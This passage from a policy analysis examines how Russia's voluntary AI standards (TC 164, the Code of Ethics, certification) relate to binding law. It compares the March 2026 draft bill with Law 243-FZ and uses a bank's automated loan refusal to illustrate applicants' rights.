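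A commission has monitored compliance with the Code since 2022. Buryaga and colleagues do not mention any penalty it can impose, and since the Code is advisory, a breach by itself does not lead to a fine or a ban. A signatory that ignores the Code probably risks little more than its reputation. The Code could gain some force if companies copy its provisions into contracts or internal rules, or if the state makes joining a condition for financial support.

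The main difference between the Code of Ethics and a standard is that a standard can state a duty more precisely. Under the Code, a company should assess the risk to human rights before introducing a system, and GOST R 72514 covers how to do this. TC 164's quality standards are more precise still, because they come with test data on which a system can fail. It is much easier to settle whether a diagnostic program reached a set accuracy on a given set of scans than whether it meets the Code's principle of responsible use. The Code's advantage is that it covers questions that are hard to measure, such as which decisions a company should leave to people.

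The Code of Ethics and TC 164's standards would fit together well, since the Code calls for evaluation standards, voluntary certification and a uniform system of measurement, and TC 164 works on all three. Buryaga and colleagues and Neznamov and colleagues discuss both the Code and the standards, but neither group reports that the Code cites a particular GOST R or that a TC 164 standard cites the Code. Many of the standards would be unlikely to cite the Code in any case, because their text comes from ISO and IEC.

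There is a similar gap between the Code and the sandboxes. Buryaga and colleagues argue that the state can make ethical principles binding by writing them into law, and they give experimental legal regimes as an example. The government could copy a clause of the Code into a programme, but Buryaga and colleagues do not name a programme in which it has done so.

### Certification and the people in common

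The clearest formal link to TC 164 is Intellimetrics (also spelled "Intellometrika"), a voluntary certification system based on the committee's standards. A certificate can only show that a system passed certain tests under certain conditions, and a later update may change how the system behaves. Neznamov and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that Intellimetrics will guarantee that algorithms perform as advertised.

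Neznamov and colleagues do not name the operator or say how many certificates have been issued. They also describe the testing in the future tense, which suggests that it had barely begun in 2025. Without the number of certificates, the certification system's existence is poor evidence that developers use TC 164's standards. Demand for certificates may also be weak as long as neither registration nor the sandbox law requires one. Krylov, however, told Shpunt that funders and the people who decide whether to adopt an AI system would eventually insist on compliance with standards, though patients and doctors would hardly trust a compliant system more.

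Standards, sandboxes and the Code of Ethics are connected in practice mostly through the organisations behind them. The Ministry of Economic Development handles sandbox applications, approved TC 164's list of priority standards together with Rosstandart, and supported the Code. Yandex tests cars in a sandbox, helped found the AI Alliance, and was among the organisations that paid for their own draft standards in 2022. Sberbank also helped found the AI Alliance and belongs to the Big Data Association, which worked on the preliminary standard for synthetic data.

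These connections let experience pass informally from one tool to another, and they may be why the Code and the standards have such similar aims. They are less useful to a small developer or a patients' group outside this circle. If a sandbox trial reveals a problem, outsiders have no rule they can rely on to bring it to TC 164's attention.

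## Whether voluntary standards have taken the place of binding AI law

Some AI in Russia has always been subject to binding law. Before July 2026, medical software already needed state registration, and the personal data law restricted automated decisions. A 2023 law also required websites with recommendation algorithms to tell users about them and publish a description of how they work. But Russia had no general law that gave duties to developers and rights to the people their systems affect. Most AI is still not covered by such a law, because Law 243-FZ applies only to large foundation models. TC 164's standards fill part of the gap by showing companies how to test and document their systems, but a person harmed by a system usually can't rely on them.

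Neznamov and colleagues mention two earlier attempts at a general law: a robotics bill that Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet company Mail.ru, proposed in 2016, and a model convention that a research centre wrote in 2017. Both were mainly meant to start a discussion. A broader bill on AI systems went to public discussion in February 2025, but it did not become law either.

### The arguments for and against relying on standards

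Neznamov and colleagues at Sberbank call Russia's mix of statutes, ethics and standards a "hybrid" approach and argue that it supports innovation while protecting the public. They cite government-backed surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023.

The surveys are decent evidence that the approach suited developers, but not that it protected the public, because they did not include patients or borrowers. Sberbank also has a lot at stake, since it develops the GigaChat language model and writes standards.

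Garbuk's committee and Rosstandart emphasize testing instead. Their argument is a good one for having tests, but it leaves open whether the tests should be compulsory. A law can also give people a way to challenge a decision, which a test can't. They may need one because a lending system, for example, can pass an accuracy test and still wrongly refuse a particular applicant.

Another argument is that parliament is too slow, but standards are no faster. Valentin Malykh, who runs language model development at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that leading new models now appear every week, while a bill took about six months on average to pass the last Duma. A GOST R takes at least that long even on a tight schedule. Law 243-FZ took just over four months from the publication of the March draft to the president's signature.

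Government resolutions are binding and, like standards, are easier to revise than statutes. Sergey Karpovich of the IT company T1 suggested to Rossiyskaya Gazeta that a law set out principles and responsibilities, and that subordinate acts contain the technical requirements. He opposed compulsory approval of every model update, saying it would be expensive and would not guarantee the absence of errors.

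Some lawyers want more than principles. In *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), the law firm BGP Litigation welcomed the March draft for its specific duties, rights for citizens and state supervision, but complained that its safeguards against automated decisions were too weak. Law firms have an interest too, since they earn money by advising on compliance. The main objection to their position is cost. Rossiyskaya Gazeta points out that large companies can afford expert reviews and legal support, while small developers may struggle, so strict rules could strengthen the biggest firms. Standards could also strengthen them, since large companies write some of the standards.

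Denis Astafyev, a fintech entrepreneur, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the requirements should depend on the risk, which would limit the cost. Medical systems need monitoring, records of failures and new checks after major changes, but the same procedures would add little safety to a program that makes greeting cards. This seems right, and it supports binding rules in some fields rather than voluntary standards everywhere.

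### What the March 2026 draft would have required

The Ministry of Digital Development published its broad AI bill on 18 March 2026 and planned for it to take effect on 1 September 2027. The draft divided duties among model developers, system operators, service owners and users. According to BGP Litigation, the draft required developers to document how a model worked, assess its likely risks and remove features that could lead to discrimination. Operators had to record incidents and immediately suspend a system if they found a threat to life, health or property. Government agencies could carry out unscheduled inspections and order operators to fix violations.

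Sellers would have had to tell customers when AI made a decision with no human involved. Citizens could have asked for an explanation of any autonomous decision that affected their rights, and for a review involving a human. In cases chosen by the government, companies would also have had to offer a service without AI. BGP Litigation warned that this would be expensive for companies that had already cut back their human customer service.

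The draft also made developers, operators and service owners liable for harm caused by defects they could have found with reasonable care, unless they had taken steps to prevent the harm. An operator that compensated a victim could recover the money from the developer if the defect was the developer's fault.

The register of trusted models was probably the most important part for TC 164. State information systems, and significant critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations, could use only models on this register. A model had to process data only in Russia and meet security requirements set by the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) and the Federal Security Service (FSB). Ministries, state corporations or the Bank of Russia would also set quality requirements for each sector. These bodies would have needed ways to measure quality, and TC 164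 already had standards for several of the sectors. They could have written their own requirements instead of using those standards, but the register gave the committee a realistic chance of its tests becoming compulsory.

### Why parliament passed a narrower law

Businesses objected to the draft, and by 21 May the government had revised its most disputed provisions. The revised draft would let developers train models on any available data, according to *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It still included trusted models. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that by 22 June the draft included only sovereign and national models, no longer required labelling of AI content, and left liability to be settled later.

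Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the cuts to criticism from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation. The council's experts found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. These reported objections help explain the changes on copyright and liability, which the Civil Code already covers. The draft would have protected original works regardless of how much AI had contributed to them, and it had its own rules on liability for harm. The objections do much less to explain why the register and the right to human review were removed. Cost to business may have mattered more for those changes.

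It is also unclear whether the March draft has been abandoned. Denuo treats it as the original version of the law. But Nikolai Lobanov, who sent the ministry comments on the draft, writes in *Мандат вместо пароля* (2026) that parliament adopted a document with a different structure and that the old draft stayed on the government's website. In July, the law firm Firm.One still cited the March draft in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) as an example of continuing work on other AI laws.

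President Putin signed Law 243-FZ on 26 July. It has just 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). The table compares it with the March draft.

| | March 2026 draft | Law 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of AI in general, with an exception for defence and state security | Large foundation models |
| Main duties | Developers, operators, service owners and users | Developers of sovereign and national models |
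| Restricted uses | Only trusted models in certain state systems | Government may allow only sovereign or national models |
| Automated decisions | Notice, explanation and human review | No equivalent rights |
| Labelling of AI audio and video | Compulsory for AI services | Optional for users |
| Liability for harm | Divided along the supply chain | Left to other legislation |

A large foundation model must have at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It must also perform many different tasks at a level comparable to a human's and serve as a base for other software. Stanislav Rumyantsev (2026), in *Один ум хорошо, а два лучше*, gives GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT and Claude as examples. The law doesn't ban foreign models, but only sovereign and national ones qualify for state support.

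Developers of sovereign and national models have three main duties. They must take organisational and technical measures to keep the model safe, set rules for its use, updating and withdrawal, and keep technical documentation detailed enough for others to assess its safety. Denuo notes that the law does not list the safety measures. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) adds that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties.

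Other companies have smaller obligations. Those that provide large models must tell users who owns the rights to the output. Platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people label AI content. When the Duma passed the bill, the deputy prime minister in charge of it told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the law was also needed to protect citizens from threats such as deepfakes. Optional labels are unlikely to do much about fraud, since fraudsters will leave them off. He said, however, that the government was working on further measures.

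The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The developers' duties, the labelling rules and the government's main powers follow on 1 March 2027. From then on, the government can reserve certain uses for sovereign or national models and set requirements to prevent risks in particular sectors. In banking and finance it needs the Bank of Russia's agreement. Systems whose models already exist or are in use on 1 March 2027 are exempt from any such reservation until 1 September 2032 if their data stays in Russia. Lobanov considers the sector powers the most practical part of the law for a company's head of IT.

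These powers could also give standards a larger role. A resolution on sector risks could make a GOST R binding by referring to it, although it could not do this with a preliminary standard. But Firm.One, Denuo and sl.legal do not mention national standards in their accounts of the law, so TC 164 may not have a part in carrying it out.

### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a large language model to score loan applicants, and the system rejects a woman's application without any employee reviewing it. What must the bank do?

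Law 243-FZ probably requires nothing of the bank. Lobanov writes that fine-tuned industry models and scoring models fall outside its definition. This may be less certain if the bank's model can still do many other things, because Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) states that a company that modifies a large foundation model can count as its developer. Even then, the three duties would apply only if the model had sovereign or national status, and none of them requires the bank to give the applicant an explanation or a new decision. Requirements for banks could follow after March 2027, but only if the government and the Bank of Russia agree on them.

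Article 16 of the 2006 personal data law, No. 152-FZ, protects the applicant much more strongly. As BGP Litigation explains, it generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal consequences for people or affect their rights and legitimate interests. The main exception is written consent. If the applicant had not given it, she could argue that the refusal was unlawful.

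BGP Litigation thinks such consent is practically impossible to obtain where AI is involved. That seems too pessimistic for a bank, whose customers already sign a lot of paperwork. The ban's bigger weakness is the word "solely". The ban should not apply if an employee considers the score and makes the final decision. But it may be hard to tell from outside whether the employee considered the case or just approved the system's recommendation.

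Under the impact-assessment standard, GOST R 72514-2026, the bank would assess in advance how the system might affect applicants and social groups, and document the results. This could reveal, for example, that the model often rejects applicants with irregular incomes. But the standard is voluntary, and following it would not entitle the applicant to a second decision.

Under the March draft, the bank would have had to tell her that AI made the decision, explain the refusal if she asked and review it with a human involved. She could also have challenged the decision before going to court. The draft required developers to remove features that could lead to discrimination based on behaviour or personal characteristics. This might have been a problem for the bank, as the developer of the fine-tuned model, because credit scoring relies largely on people's past behaviour. A regulator or court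 would have had to decide which scoring was still legitimate.

BGP Litigation nevertheless considers the draft's protection clearly weaker than Article 16, because the draft would have required notice and allowed appeals but set no requirements for explainability or data quality. The firm also lists a right to an explanation among the draft's benefits, so it presumably means that this right would be of little use if the bank could not explain its own model. The criticism is fair, but the two might have worked well together, with Article 16 limiting fully automated decisions and the draft giving people a way to contest them.

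Lobanov complained that the draft's requirements depended on who owned a system, not on how much damage an error could do. A bank would be subject to them as part of critical infrastructure, while a crypto exchange with the same scoring system would not. According to BGP Litigation, the register covered only infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations, so some private banks might have been left out too.

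### What the law leaves to standards

The law's three duties do not apply to companies that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on top of someone else's model. TC 164 has published the first draft of a preliminary standard for systems in which several agents work together, "Artificial Intelligence. Multi-agent Systems. General Provisions", written by Sberbank's corporate architecture department. The committee has not yet approved the draft, and the standard would be voluntary even if approved.

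Lobanov predicts that it will matter anyway. He argues that such documents become binding through procurement and contracts with large customers, and that customers will ask suppliers of agents about compliance in tender documents before a regulator does. This is plausible, because procurement law already pushes public buyers towards national standards, and a company as large as Sberbank could require its suppliers to follow a standard that its own staff wrote.

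But Lobanov does not cite a tender that includes the draft, and buyers have little reason to use a text that may still change. A document of general provisions may also contain few requirements that a supplier could clearly fail. One part of his prediction is easy to fulfil, because the law gives regulators little to check in a company that only builds agents. A better test will be whether buyers reject bids because an agent does not comply with the standard. If they do, the standard will work much like a binding rule for their suppliers, but it will still give the public no rights.

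The preliminary standard on synthetic data, which the Big Data Association worked on, deals with a different gap. Law 243-FZ allows developers of sovereign and national models to train them on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available. It makes no such exception for personal data, and Denuo points out that the personal data law still applies in full, even to data from open sources. Developers therefore have a good reason to use synthetic data instead, and a standard can help them agree on how to make and check it, but it can't exempt them from the personal data law if the data turns out to identify someone.

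Large developers can influence more than the standards. According to Firm.One, the law's support measures for developers of sovereign and national models include the opportunity to help write ethical rules for AI and propose changes to state policy. It makes sense to consult companies because they know the technology well, but the people their systems affect have no comparable role.

### The rules still to come

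In October 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development announced that it was preparing six resolutions to fill in the details of Law 243-FZ, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The law leaves the government to decide how a model gains sovereign or national status and how to check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Testing a model against such values is harder than testing it against a set of medical scans, so TC 164's experience may be of limited use for that check. It is more relevant to the safety measures and technical documentation that developers will need by March.

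The ministry is already the authorised body for AI under the law, as the Moskva agency reported, and a draft government resolution would make it the main regulator. This may not help TC 164, because the ministry would have to take up work that the Ministry of Economic Development had ordered if it wanted to use the committee's standards.

Experts have meanwhile published a proposed bill, "On the Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems", which revives several ideas from the March draft. It would create a register of trusted AI systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in some cases and require human review of important decisions. It would also set requirements for producers and operators and define who is responsible for errors. If parliament passed it, the loan applicant would probably have a right to a review, and TC 164 might have another chance to supply the tests for a register.

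Parliament may reopen the subject soon. When the Duma passed Law 243-FZ in July, its chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law and said deputies would have to return to its main provisions by the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).
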